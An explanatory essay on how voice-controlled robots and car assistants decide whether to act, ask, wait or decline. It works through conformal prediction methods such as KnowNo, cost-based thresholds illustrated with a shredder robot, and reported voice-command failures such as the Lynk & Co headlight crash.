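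Several microphones can show where a voice is coming from. Latif and colleagues cite a test on smart glasses in which this raised the share of other people's conversation that the system correctly ignored from 85.4% to 93.9%. A robot would probably gain less, because its owner could be anywhere in the room, while a wearer's mouth is always in the same place relative to the glasses.

Latif and colleagues had the same audio model detect whether speech was meant for it, once from the recording and once from a transcript. Their system acted on 7.9% of speech meant for someone else when it used the recording, and 21.6% when it used the transcript. So in a conventional design, the addressedness detector should receive the audio as well as the recogniser's text.

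*Speaker verification* compares a voice with an earlier recording of the user. It becomes less accurate when people talk over each other or the speech is short, as in "Shred it." Latif and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for speaker verification on the short commands that home robots receive, but they did test a whole system on commands from a different speaker, which it should have ignored. It stayed silent 65.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the underlying model acted without separate checks. The system still responded to about a third of these commands, which is too many to rely on it for security.

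A robot then has to combine its estimates. In one example, Latif and colleagues assume a 90% chance that the speech was meant for the agent, an 85% chance that the voice belongs to the account holder and a 55% chance that the words are right. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.55, or about 42%. Even if each chance were 95%, the combined chance would be only about 86%. The estimates may not be independent, though, because one noisy recording could cause errors in all three.

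### When the words are right but the meaning is unclear

Even with a perfect transcript of a command from the right person, a robot may not know what to do. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates ambiguity from uncertainty and vagueness, which researchers often confuse with it. A robot told to pick up a toy car that it can't see is uncertain because it lacks information about the world. A command to clean "this messy area" is vague because the area has no clear boundary. The robot may find the toy car by looking around, but it can't learn that way how old a document must be to count as one of "the old papers".

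An assistant can detect an unclear command by asking a language model directly. CLARA, a method that *Take That for Me* (2025) builds on, has the model label each command as either clear or "ambiguous or impossible". For a command like "take that", *Take That for Me* first tries to identify the object the speaker means, and generates a question only if it can't.

*SIL* (2025) has the language model interpret the same command several times, with different amounts of randomness, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Given "Shred the papers", the model might choose the junk mail six times and the contracts four times, which would be a strong sign that the command is uncertain. If the model chose the junk mail every time, the command might be clear, or the model might have a consistent bias.

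*MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that gives each possible meaning a probability and keeps the smallest set of meanings whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. It then asks a yes-or-no question about something like colour or position if it expects a better result from asking than from acting on its best guess. However, these probabilities are the robot's own estimates, and if they are overconfident, the right meaning could be missing from the set much more than 10% of the time.

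### KnowNo: acting when one option survives

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set the cutoff using cases where the right answer is known, instead of trusting the model's probabilities. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and lists four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
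2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.
3. Before the robot goes into use, the developers run these steps on a set of calibration examples and label the right option in each. They use the results to choose a cutoff.
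4. In use, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cutoff. If one survives, it acts. If several survive, it asks a person to choose.

To set the cutoff, the developers calculate 1 minus the score of the *right* option for each of the N calibration examples. A high value means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. If they will accept a failure rate of ε, they sort the values from lowest to highest and take:

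q̂ = the value in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". The robot then keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose the developers have 99 calibration examples and accept a failure rate of 10%. They need the value in position ⌈100 × 0.9⌉, which is 90. If the 90th value is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.20. The robot's owner now says "Shred the papers on the desk", and there are two piles:

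| Option | Score for "Shred the papers on the desk" | Score for "Shred the junk mail on the desk" |
|---|---|---|
| A: Shred the junk mail by the lamp | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| B: Shred the contracts by the keyboard | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| C: Shred both piles | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| D: Leave both piles alone | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| E: An option not listed here | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the first command, A and B both pass the cutoff, so the robot asks which pile to shred. For the second, only A passes, so the robot shreds the junk mail. If the developers accepted a failure rate of only 1%, they would need the 99th value, which is the highest. If that were 0.96, the cutoff would drop to 0.04 and the contracts would pass even for the second command, so the robot would ask about an instruction that most people would find clear.

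The method works if a new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, because it is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. In the first calculation, the new case's right option has at least a 90% chance of surviving, because its value has at least that chance of being no higher than the 90th value. This is true even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A worse model leaves more wrong options above the cutoff, so the robot has to ask more questions.

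That guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, and the success rate with their particular set could be lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cutoff so that the target success rate would hold for 99% of such sets. Their formula requires calibrating to about 89% to reach a target of 85%. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. For longer tasks, they recorded the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

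KnowNo's first tests were in simulation, where an arm moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions that included phrases such as "a few blocks". Over 200 trials in each of three settings, KnowNo came closer to the 85% target than any of the other methods. Tests on real robots followed. The main comparison was with a simpler method that keeps the highest-scoring options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, much as *MIGU* does.

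| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75%: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting toy food: simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting toy food: never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, target 85%: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen: simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen: never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

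Asking greatly improved success in both tests. KnowNo met its planning targets and asked less often than the simpler method, though its rates of asking, 67% and 92%, were still high. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a household robot given ordinary commands should ask less often. In the kitchen, the robot planned 87% of the tasks correctly but completed only 76%, because the guarantee covers the plan, not the grasping and carrying that follow.

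Another version of the kitchen test used no physical robot and ran on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 model, which tended to favour the answer options labelled D and E, whatever they stood for. KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

### What the guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new commands resemble the calibration examples. Khan tested a similar assumption for temperature scaling, in simulations of a robot that commits to an object before the speaker has finished. When Khan calibrated the model with words from its training data, it performed very well on familiar language, but on new words it was right only 81% of the time when it committed, despite a cutoff of 90%. Calibrating with words that were new to the model raised this to 92%.

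In the better version, raising the cutoff from 85% to 95% changed no decisions, because the model's confidence was close to 100% whenever it chose an object. It still chose the wrong object for about 4% to 5% of the instructions with unfamiliar wording. Raising the shredder's cutoff within that range would therefore give its owner no extra protection. Khan's results come from a small set of artificial instructions, but a home robot is also likely to encounter words, rooms and voices that its developers didn't include.

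Another problem for irreversible actions is that the guarantee averages over all commands and counts every error equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong cup or shreds a contract by mistake. If a robot receives 1,000 commands and 10 involve the shredder, a 95% success rate allows 50 failures, which could include all 10 shredding commands.

Developers could calibrate separately for irreversible commands and require a much lower failure rate, but they would need many more examples. For a failure rate of ε, the formula requires at least 1/ε − 1 examples, because with fewer, the required position is past the end of the list. Limiting failures to one in a thousand therefore takes at least 999 labelled examples of irreversible commands. Few households would produce that many, and examples written by the developers might not resemble what people really say.

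KnowNo also assumes that the instruction was transcribed correctly. If the recogniser drops "Don't" from "Don't shred the pile" and there's only one pile on the desk, the planner receives a clear command. It gives "Shred the pile" nearly all the probability, no other option remains, and the robot acts without asking.

In principle, developers could account for mishearing by calibrating with recordings of real commands, each labelled with what the speaker wanted. But if 4% of the commands reached the planner with a changed meaning, the right options in those cases would usually have scores close to zero. To promise 99% success, the developers would have to set the cutoff low enough to include most of those options. Nearly every other option would then pass too, and the robot would ask about almost everything. A robot that mishears 4% of its commands can't be right 99% of the time without a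 lot of help. Better hearing, or a separate check for mishearing, would help more than adjusting the cutoff again.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge two more assumptions. The description of the scene must include the relevant objects, so the guarantee does not cover a pile hidden behind the monitor. The person must also answer the robot's questions correctly.

### Methods since KnowNo

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts what each would do and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles images and text then scores the descriptions, along with "none of the above". If conformal prediction leaves one movement, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several options, the robot asks the user what they want. If only "none of the above" remains,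 the robot asks a person to correct its movements, since more information about the user's wishes wouldn't help.

Before scoring, the model lists what the user might have meant. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", it considers both a left-handed and a right-handed user, so it is less likely to choose the right-hand hole just because all ten movements lead there. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it found ambiguity almost everywhere, and in some tests it called for clarification on nearly every instruction.

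The researchers calibrated the system on 80 examples and aimed for 85%. In a cup-moving task with a real arm, an earlier method without calibration raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, and calibrated questions added another 15. The test used only 20 ambiguous instructions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The guarantee depends on accurate predictions of what each movement will do. A robot that fails to foresee paper entering the shredder would describe the wrong outcome.

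In *Knowing When to Ask*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) focus on whether the answer to a question would change the plan. Their drone takes spoken search-and-rescue instructions such as "Get the medicine from the box and deliver it to the person." A language model estimates how likely each visible object is to be the target, and the drone seeks more information if several objects pass a cutoff. The software asks about possible obstacles only if they affect the choice of route.

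In tests with a real drone and three spoken commands, this cut the average number of questions from 2.7 to 1.3, compared with asking about every doubt. Both approaches succeeded every time, while a drone that never asked succeeded with only one command in three. By the same logic, a robot facing two piles of junk mail doesn't need to ask which one its owner meant if shredding either would be fine. However, the drone's estimates of the target come directly from the language model, without a calibration step like KnowNo's, and the tests covered only three commands.

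A second mode uses no speech. The software uses a person's distance from each task and direction of movement to infer which task they are heading for. In physical tests, its top guess was right 95% of the time, but in simulations where people behaved ambiguously, it was right only 71% of the time. Cues like these could help a home robot, for example if its owner is walking towards one of the piles. The drone does not yet combine the two modes by asking when the person's movements are unclear.

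*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check for household robots that receive a new instruction while still working on an old one. A language model checks whether each requested action matches exactly one of the robot's skills and whether the instruction makes the location clear. If either check fails, the robot asks a question and offers a short list of possibilities based on its skills and the rooms in the house.

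This check needs no calibration data, and people can easily see why it led to a question. But it depends on the language model reading the instruction correctly. On 120 written test cases, the system chose the right response 74.2% of the time with a small language model, and misread instructions caused 28 of its 31 errors. Most errors led to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong action. The check also covers only the action and the location. "Shred the papers on the desk" names one skill and one place, so it could pass both tests even if the desk holds both junk mail and contracts.

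## When should it act, ask, wait or decline?

A 90% chance of having understood a command is good enough for fetching a cup, but not for shredding a contract. Latif and colleagues derive a rule for how high the chance needs to be. In their rule, p is the probability that carrying out the command is what an authorised speaker wanted. Four other quantities describe what is at stake, all on the same scale:

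- G is the gain from carrying out the right action.
- C is the cost of carrying out a wrong action, which is higher if the action is irreversible.
- k is the cost of asking, in the speaker's time and patience.
- M is the cost of ignoring a genuine request.

### Acting or asking

If the robot acts, it gains G with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p:

value of acting = pG − (1 − p)C

Suppose for now that somebody was talking to the robot and that a question always settles what they meant. The robot then does the right thing, at the price of one question:

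value of asking = G − k

Acting is at least as good as asking when pG − (1 − p)C ≥ G − k. Rearranging gives (1 − p)(G + C) ≤ k, and therefore:

act if p ≥ 1 − k / (G + C)

This is the *action threshold*. With G = 1 and k = 0.3, the values Latif and colleagues use, it is 0.85 for an action with C = 1, about 0.97 for C = 10, and 0.9997 for C = 1,000.

The left side of the rearranged inequality, (1 − p)(G + C), is the *expected regret* of acting, which is how much the robot loses on average by acting now instead of with full information. The robot should ask when this regret is greater than the loss from asking. At p = 0.9 and C = 10, the regret is 1.1 and the loss from asking is 0.3, so it should ask.

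People also seem to weigh how ambiguous a request is and how serious a mistake would be. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people rated how they would respond to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there was more than one cabinet, but no higher with three than with two. People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this effect was smaller. The situations were imagined, so the participants' choices caused no real damage or irritation.

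Values like C = 10 are easier to judge in units of time. If being asked a question is as bad for the robot's owner as losing five seconds, then 0.3 on this scale is five seconds, C = 10 is less than three minutes, and C = 1,000 is about four and a half hours. Latif and colleagues use C = 10 for their high-risk actions, which include payments and messages. That value seems too low for a robot with a shredder, because replacing a signed contract could easily take half a day. If the action might injure someone, even 1,000 is far too low.

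### How sure can the robot be?

Acting is right only if the speech was meant for the robot, the speaker had the authority to request the action, and the robot understood the request correctly. The probability p that all three are true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, a limit that Latif and colleagues call the *evidence bound*.

With the three independent 95% estimates from earlier, p is about 0.86, which is enough to act without asking only if C is about 1.1 or less. For C = 10, p would have to reach 0.97. Dependence between the failures wouldn't raise it that far, since p would be 0.95 if they always occurred together and 0.85 if they never did. If the failures are independent, the robot would have to be about 99.1% sure of each of the three to reach that threshold.

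Better speech recognition alone therefore can't justify an irreversible action. Suppose the transcript is perfect and the speaker's identity is certain, but 3% of the speech the robot accepts is meant for someone else, as with the camera-assisted detector described earlier. Then p is at most 0.97, just under the exact threshold of 0.973.

The formula has no separate term for ambiguity because it treats the meaning as part of the content. A robot that is 95% sure of the words still has to work out which pile of paper they refer to. If it is also 95% sure of that, p falls to about 0.81, which is too low to act without asking, even when C = 1.

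### Acting or declining

A robot that declines a genuine request loses M. Acting is at least as good when pG − (1 − p)C ≥ −M, which gives:

act if p ≥ (C − M) / (C + G)

The table compares the two thresholds for G = 1, k = 0.3 and M = 0. M = 0 means that declining causes no loss, perhaps because the owner can easily shred the papers themselves.

| Cost of a wrong action (C) | p needed to act instead of asking | p needed to act instead of declining |
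|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.9997 | 0.9990 |

A question that always works is worth 0.7 here and declining is worth 0, so the robot should never decline if it can ask such a question. Declining is better when nobody is there to answer or when the answer won't be reliable enough.

A higher M lowers the threshold for acting instead of declining. At M = 0.5 and C = 10, the robot should act if p is at least 0.864. For someone who can't reach a light switch, M may be larger than the penalty for switching on the wrong lamp, in which case the robot should act on its best guess rather than do nothing.

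This rule assumes that the speaker wanted something from the robot, so declining incurs a loss of M even if the robot has misread the request. With a possible "stop", the doubt is usually about whether anyone said it, and carrying on does harm only if someone did. The threshold is then C / (C + G + M). If a needless pause counts as a loss of 1 and ignoring a real "stop" counts as a loss of 1,000, the robot should halt whenever the probability that someone said "stop" is above about 0.1%.

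A similar sum shows when to ask and when to stay silent. If α is the probability that the speech was meant for the robot, asking is worth αG − k and silence is worth −αM, so the robot should ask if α is greater than k / (G + M). With M = 0, that is only 0.3, and a robot following the rule would often question people who were talking to each other. Latif and colleagues note that designers should set a higher bar, because questioning a bystander has a social cost. If that cost is b, the condition becomes:

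ask if α > (k + b) / (G + M + b)

For b = 1, as bad as carrying out a wrong low-risk action, the robot should ask only if α is above 0.65.

### Shredding the papers

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its owner wants it to shred the papers on the desk. It asks, "Shred the papers on the desk?" If the robot has understood correctly, it hears "yes" 98% of the time. If it has misunderstood, it still hears "yes" 5% of the time, perhaps because it mishears "no" or picks up another voice, or because the owner agrees without listening.

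Bayes' rule gives the probability that the robot is right after it hears "yes":

(0.9 × 0.98) / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.882 / 0.887 ≈ 0.994

If it hears anything else, the probability falls to about 0.16, and it should leave the papers alone.

For C = 10, 0.994 is above both thresholds in the table, so the robot should start shredding. For C = 1,000, it is below both and shredding would lose 4.6 on average, so the robot should decline or ask its owner to confirm another way, such as by pressing a button.

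In the second case, the robot shouldn't ask the spoken question at all. It would have to decline whatever it heard, so the question would use up its owner's patience for nothing. To see when a question is worthwhile, suppose the robot shreds the papers if it hears "yes" and declines otherwise. Before asking, it has an 88.2% chance of hearing a correct "yes" and a 0.5% chance of hearing a false one:

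value of asking = 0.882G − 0.005C − k

| Cost of wrongly shredding (C) | Act now | Ask, then act on a "yes" | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0 | Act |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0 | Ask |
| 100 | −9.10 | 0.08 | 0 | Ask |
| 1,000 | −99.10 | −4.42 | 0 | Decline |

With these numbers, the robot should act if C is below about 3, ask if it is between 3 and 116, and decline if it is higher.

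### When questions fail

People don't always answer. They may have left the room, or they may say something too vague to help. Latif and colleagues assume that a question resolves the request with probability q, and that the robot otherwise does nothing and loses M. The action threshold becomes:

act if p ≥ 1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + k) / (G + C)

With q = 0.5, M = 0 and C = 10, the threshold drops from 0.973 to 0.927. The robot acts on weaker evidence when its owner often doesn't answer because the formula compares acting only with asking, and asking has become less useful. The robot can also decline, so it should act only if p is at least 0.909. If fewer than 30% of questions succeed, declining is better than asking, and 0.909 is the threshold that applies. An unanswered question gives the robot no new reason to act, so it shouldn't treat silence after "Shred the papers on the desk?" as a "yes".

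False answers are a bigger problem than missing ones when a mistaken action would do great harm. At C = 100, asking is worthwhile if the robot hears a false "yes" 5% of the time, but not at 6%. At C = 10, asking is worthwhile until the rate reaches 58%.

An assistant that asks about a misheard command may mishear the answer for the same reason. Doshi and Roy, in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, tested a robotic wheelchair that heard "copy" when a user mentioned the coffee machine, and made the same mistake in a later conversation. Asking the user to repeat the destination would have produced more of the same evidence. The chair did better by asking "Do you want to go to the coffee machine area?", because the user's answer, "Yup", didn't contain the confusing word.

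For the same reason, a second "yes" may add much less evidence than the first. If the errors in the two answers were independent, two "yes" answers would raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.9997, high enough to justify shredding the papers even at C = 1,000. But if a false "yes" came from a television quiz show or an owner who wasn't listening, the second answer could easily have the same cause. In the worst case, it would leave the probability at 0.994. A button press is better evidence because background noise can't produce one.

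### When to wait

Waiting costs time but may reveal a correction or a condition. Latif and colleagues compare the value of the best immediate choice, Vₜ, with its expected value after listening a little longer:

stop waiting when E[Vₜ₊Δₜ] − Vₜ ≤ λΔt

E is the expected value, Δt is the extra listening time and λ is the penalty per unit of delay. The robot should keep listening as long as the expected gain exceeds the penalty for the delay.

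Suppose the robot has heard "Shred the papers on the desk" and is certain of every word, but there's a 2% chance that the speaker is about to add "once I've copied them". Listening for another 0.4 seconds would reveal the addition and, at the rate Latif and colleagues use, carry a penalty of 0.05. Waiting avoids a 2% chance of losing C, which is worth 0.02 × C. This exceeds the penalty only when C is above 2.5, so the robot should start if C is 1 and wait if C is 10.

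If the speaker stays silent for those 0.4 seconds, the chance of an addition might fall to 0.3%. At C = 10, further waiting would gain only 0.03, so the robot should start. At C = 1,000, starting would still lose about 2 on average, so the robot should ask instead, provided the answer is reliable.

In a simulation by Latif and colleagues, software that acted immediately followed the speaker's uncorrected words in 38.6% of high-risk requests that contained a correction. Waiting for the end of every high-risk request reduced this to 2.4% and increased the average delay across all requests by 0.44 seconds. Waiting for the end of every request, including low-risk ones, increased the average delay by 1.08 seconds and prevented no more of these errors.

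A robot can't wait indefinitely. According to Khan, people prefer a robot to reply about one second after a request. His method uses a single probability cutoff to decide, after each word, whether to commit, wait or ask. A single cutoff is easy to understand and adjust, but it doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so the robot would need as much evidence to pick up a cup as to shred a document.

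The hard part of the waiting rule is predicting what the speaker will say next, which Latif and colleagues describe as an open problem. People can make this easier by agreeing on a signal. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* describes a policy for timing replies that takes the conversation history into account, including temporary agreements to wait until the user says they have finished. For example, an owner sorting papers could tell the robot not to shred anything until they say "ready".

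### Where the rule comes from

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The system rejects the case if the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of t, the threshold is 1 − t. The action threshold has the same form, with k / (G + C) in place of t. The main difference is that a rejected case goes to someone else, while asking a question gives the robot new evidence and another chance to decide.

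Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule appointments. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, started a conversation if it was above that threshold, and opened the calendar without asking if it was above a second, higher threshold.

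Those thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for action should rise. It should fall if the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure, such as showing the whole week when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting. A robot can similarly put the papers in a tray beside the shredder, which saves its owner some work and is easy to undo.

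Paek and Horvitz, in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, extended the approach to spoken conversation. Their software tracked separately whether it had the user's attention, whether it had caught the words and whether it understood the goal. They called one combination "signal but no channel", meaning that the system had heard speech that was probably meant for someone else. In one example, a visitor asked their prototype receptionist to contact Fred Smith, and the recogniser produced "I am here to visit Fred Smith way you contact in". The system was still confident enough about the visitor's goal to call Smith, which was sensible because a needless phone call does little harm.

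Their software also calculated the *value of information*, which is how much knowing the answer to a particular question would improve its decision on average. This could lead it to ask about the cause of a problem, such as whether other people had entered the room, instead of asking the user to repeat the words.

A conversation may need several questions, and the best one to ask now depends on what might come later. Researchers often model this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The software can't observe the user's intention directly, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates them all after every answer. If the intention doesn't change during the conversation, the update is the same calculation as for the "yes" above:

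new probability of an intention ∝ old probability × chance of hearing that answer given the intention

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the software scales the results so they add up to 1. It then chooses the question or action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the conversation.

*Spoken Dialog Management for Robots* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) applied this approach to a robot. In noisy conditions, the robot made fewer mistakes than with a similar planner that ignored uncertainty about the user's intention, and it adjusted its behaviour automatically as speech recognition got worse. Doshi and Roy's wheelchair also kept a probability for each destination. In 57 conversations with four people, it never tried to take anyone to the wrong place. That is encouraging, but 57 successes can't rule out an error rate of about 5%, and a wheelchair that sets off for the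 wrong place can usually turn round.

Solving these models exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows, according to *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013). Williams (2010) reports in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that the method worked well on "toy" systems but caused problems when applied directly to real ones. According to Latif and colleagues, today's audio agents have largely abandoned both the explicit probabilities and the confirmations of these older systems.

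Language models have made some of the calculations easier to approximate. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimated the probability of each user goal, simulated the possible answers to a question and re-estimated the probabilities after each answer. The agent asked the question with the highest expected benefit if that benefit outweighed the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests used text agents without bodies, and they represented high stakes by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal, which is a different problem from avoiding an irreversible loss.

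### Aren't the costs just guesses?

Nobody can say whether wrongly shredding a contract is exactly 1,000 times as bad as correctly shredding junk mail is good. Users can't easily supply such numbers either. Doshi and Roy found it difficult to explain to people in their laboratory how to enter reward values that would make the wheelchair behave as those people wanted.

For most decisions, though, a rough estimate of C is enough. In the shredding example, asking is the best choice for any C between about 3 and 116, so a designer who estimates 20 could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction and still decide correctly. Mistakes matter more near the boundaries, where assuming the higher value of C is safer.

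The robot can estimate the loss from discarding a pile without knowing exactly what is in it. If there's a 1% chance that the pile contains something worth 1,000, and otherwise the loss would be only 1, the average loss is about 11. The robot should therefore treat an unknown pile as fairly valuable even if it is almost certainly junk.

As Horvitz points out, a confidence threshold set by hand still implies a view about costs. With G = 1 and k = 0.3, a designer who requires 99% confidence before shredding is implicitly setting C at 29. Writing the costs down at least lets other people see and challenge them.

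The wheelchair had a more practical way to learn its users' preferences. It could tell a user that they "may" want to go to the printer, or that they "definitely" do if it was more confident, then ask whether to set off. A cautious user could say no to the first version and yes to the second. The chair used the answers to narrow down how much the user disliked mistakes and questions, without asking for numbers. The share of conversations that included such a question fell from 79% in the first half of the trial to 48% in the second. This method works for learning how someone feels about a detour to the wrong printer, but it is less suitable for a shredder, because a user may underestimate a loss they have never experienced.

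### What if the probabilities are wrong?

A robot that overestimates p will act too often. Suppose it estimates p at 0.98 when the true value is 0.90, and C is 10. It calculates that acting is worth 0.78 and asking 0.70, so it acts. At the true p, acting loses 0.1 on average. Such overestimates are realistic because recognisers tend to be overconfident in noise.

The estimated probabilities for the answer can also be wrong. If developers tested 100 misunderstood commands and the robot heard a false "yes" five times, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. At C = 100, the question is worth asking if the rate is near 2% but useless if it is near 11%.

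One remedy is to cap p at the robot's past accuracy in similar conditions. If it has misheard 4% of commands in a noisy kitchen, p shouldn't exceed 0.96 there, whatever the recogniser's confidence score. That cap is below the threshold for C = 10, so the robot would ask.

An even simpler remedy is to confirm every high-risk command, however confident the robot is. This was the best policy in Latif and colleagues' main simulation, which divided actions into only two levels of risk. When they made the simulated recogniser overconfident, systems that ignored risk got about 7% of high-risk actions wrong, compared with at most 0.3% for tuned or calibrated systems that took risk into account. Those figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how errors occur, but the advantage makes sense because a system that always confirms before shredding doesn't need to distinguish a p of 0.98 from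 one of 0.90.

Even after the user answers a confirmation question, the robot still has to judge the probability p. For C = 1,000 and M = 0, p must be at least 0.9990 for the robot to act, and very few developers will have enough data to tell 0.999 from 0.994. Developers who can't tell them apart shouldn't let the robot shred a contract based on a spoken "yes".

### Should every harm have a price?

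The formulas measure the harm of destroying a document and the annoyance of a question on the same scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own model, because an overlong answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and there is "no obvious common currency" for the two.

This matters in practice because a large enough k can outweigh any finite C. At C = 1,000 and k = 0.3, a robot needs p to be at least 0.9997 before it acts without asking. If its owner becomes so tired of questions that k rises to 30, the threshold falls to 0.97. The owner may be entitled to make that choice about their own papers. But if the action could injure a child or destroy a tenant's only copy of a lease, someone else would bear the harm, and the owner's impatience is a poor reason to accept the risk.

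The best reply is for designers to bar the robot from taking certain actions on speech alone, and to use costs and probabilities only to choose among the rest. Barring an action is equivalent to setting C at infinity, which raises the threshold to 1, and a robot that relies on speech can never reach it. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* similarly distinguishes what a model has learned to do from the permissions that the surrounding software enforces. In a home with a robot, a shredder that stays locked until someone presses a button would enforce such a limit even if every probability in the robot's calculation were wrong.

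Absolute limits also have drawbacks. A person who can't use their hands may be unable to press the button, and a rule that protects other people's documents could stop them from disposing of their own. For them, M is high, and the designer should provide another way to confirm, such as a head-operated switch, before ruling the action out.

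## Which actions should never depend on a spoken command alone?

A moving car shouldn't turn off its headlights just because someone seems to have asked it to. On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, a small electric SUV, did so at speed on an unlit road in China and crashed.

### The Lynk & Co crash

Someone in a car asked its voice assistant to "turn off all reading lights", according to 黄 (2026) in *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The headlights went out too. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the driver asked the assistant to turn them back on, but it replied that the "operation could not be completed", and the car then hit a barrier.

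The next day, Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co executive, apologised on the social network Weibo. The company had already sent cars a software update, and while the car is moving, drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand.

Reports disagree on several details. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, first put the crash in the early hours, then in the evening in a later report. In most accounts the driver gave the command, but in Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) a passenger did. InsideEVs reported that the car hit the median, while Ismail's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (2026) reported that it hit a barrier off the right side of the road. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) identifies Mu as the company's chief executive, but Gasgoo's *Voice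 command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) identifies Mu as the deputy general manager of sales.

The accounts also disagree about how the assistant failed, which matters more for designers. Internet Info Agency, which reported no injuries, said the assistant didn't respond when the driver repeatedly tried to wake it. That is a different fault from recognizing a request and refusing it.

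The reports mostly attribute the crash to misinterpretation. According to Internet Info Agency, the software interpreted "all reading lights" as all the vehicle's lights. If so, a perfect transcript would not have prevented the crash. However, the reports don't include the car's transcript, and the result would have been the same if the recogniser had dropped the word "reading". Lynk & Co's update covers both possibilities because it blocks the action regardless of how the software transcribes or interprets the command.

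Even a short delay in restoring headlights is dangerous. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to get the lights back covers nearly 140 metres in the dark.

After the crash, owners of other cars tried similar commands. Internet Info Agency reported that "turn off all lights" also turned off the headlights of moving cars made by Zeekr, which owns Lynk & Co, and the exterior lights of a Deepal S05. Tesla's software told drivers to park first, and Xiaomi's required the car to be in Park. Zeekr's customer support had said that its cars normally had the same restriction.

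Ismail reports that cars mostly refused commands that named the headlights, but some obeyed vaguer commands about all the lights. This suggests that the developers had blocked certain phrases but left other ways to operate the same switch. According to 黄, Zeekr acknowledged the fault in some models, changed how its software handles vague commands and began checking other functions that affect driving safety. Lynk & Co's fix looks more dependable, because developers can't anticipate every phrase that might be taken to include the headlights.

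### When not acting does the damage

Voice control can also fail in the opposite way, by not carrying out a command. In a case that 黄 reported in July 2026, a passenger in Hainan, in southern China, filmed a ride-hailing driver repeatedly telling the car to close its sunroof in a downpour. It stayed open, and rain soaked the interior until someone closed the sunroof by hand.

An engineer told 黄 that rain, wind and road noise can drown out a voice, and that damp can affect microphones in the roof. Engineers at several carmakers said poor voice response in heavy rain was a common problem. So voice control was likely to fail in the weather that made closing the sunroof urgent.

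In the Z20, a hand control should have been the only way to turn off the headlights while driving. In the ride-hailing car, a hand control served as the backup when speech recognition failed. A headlight switch on the dashboard provides that backup, but a misunderstood command can still turn the headlights off unless the software also blocks voice commands from doing so.

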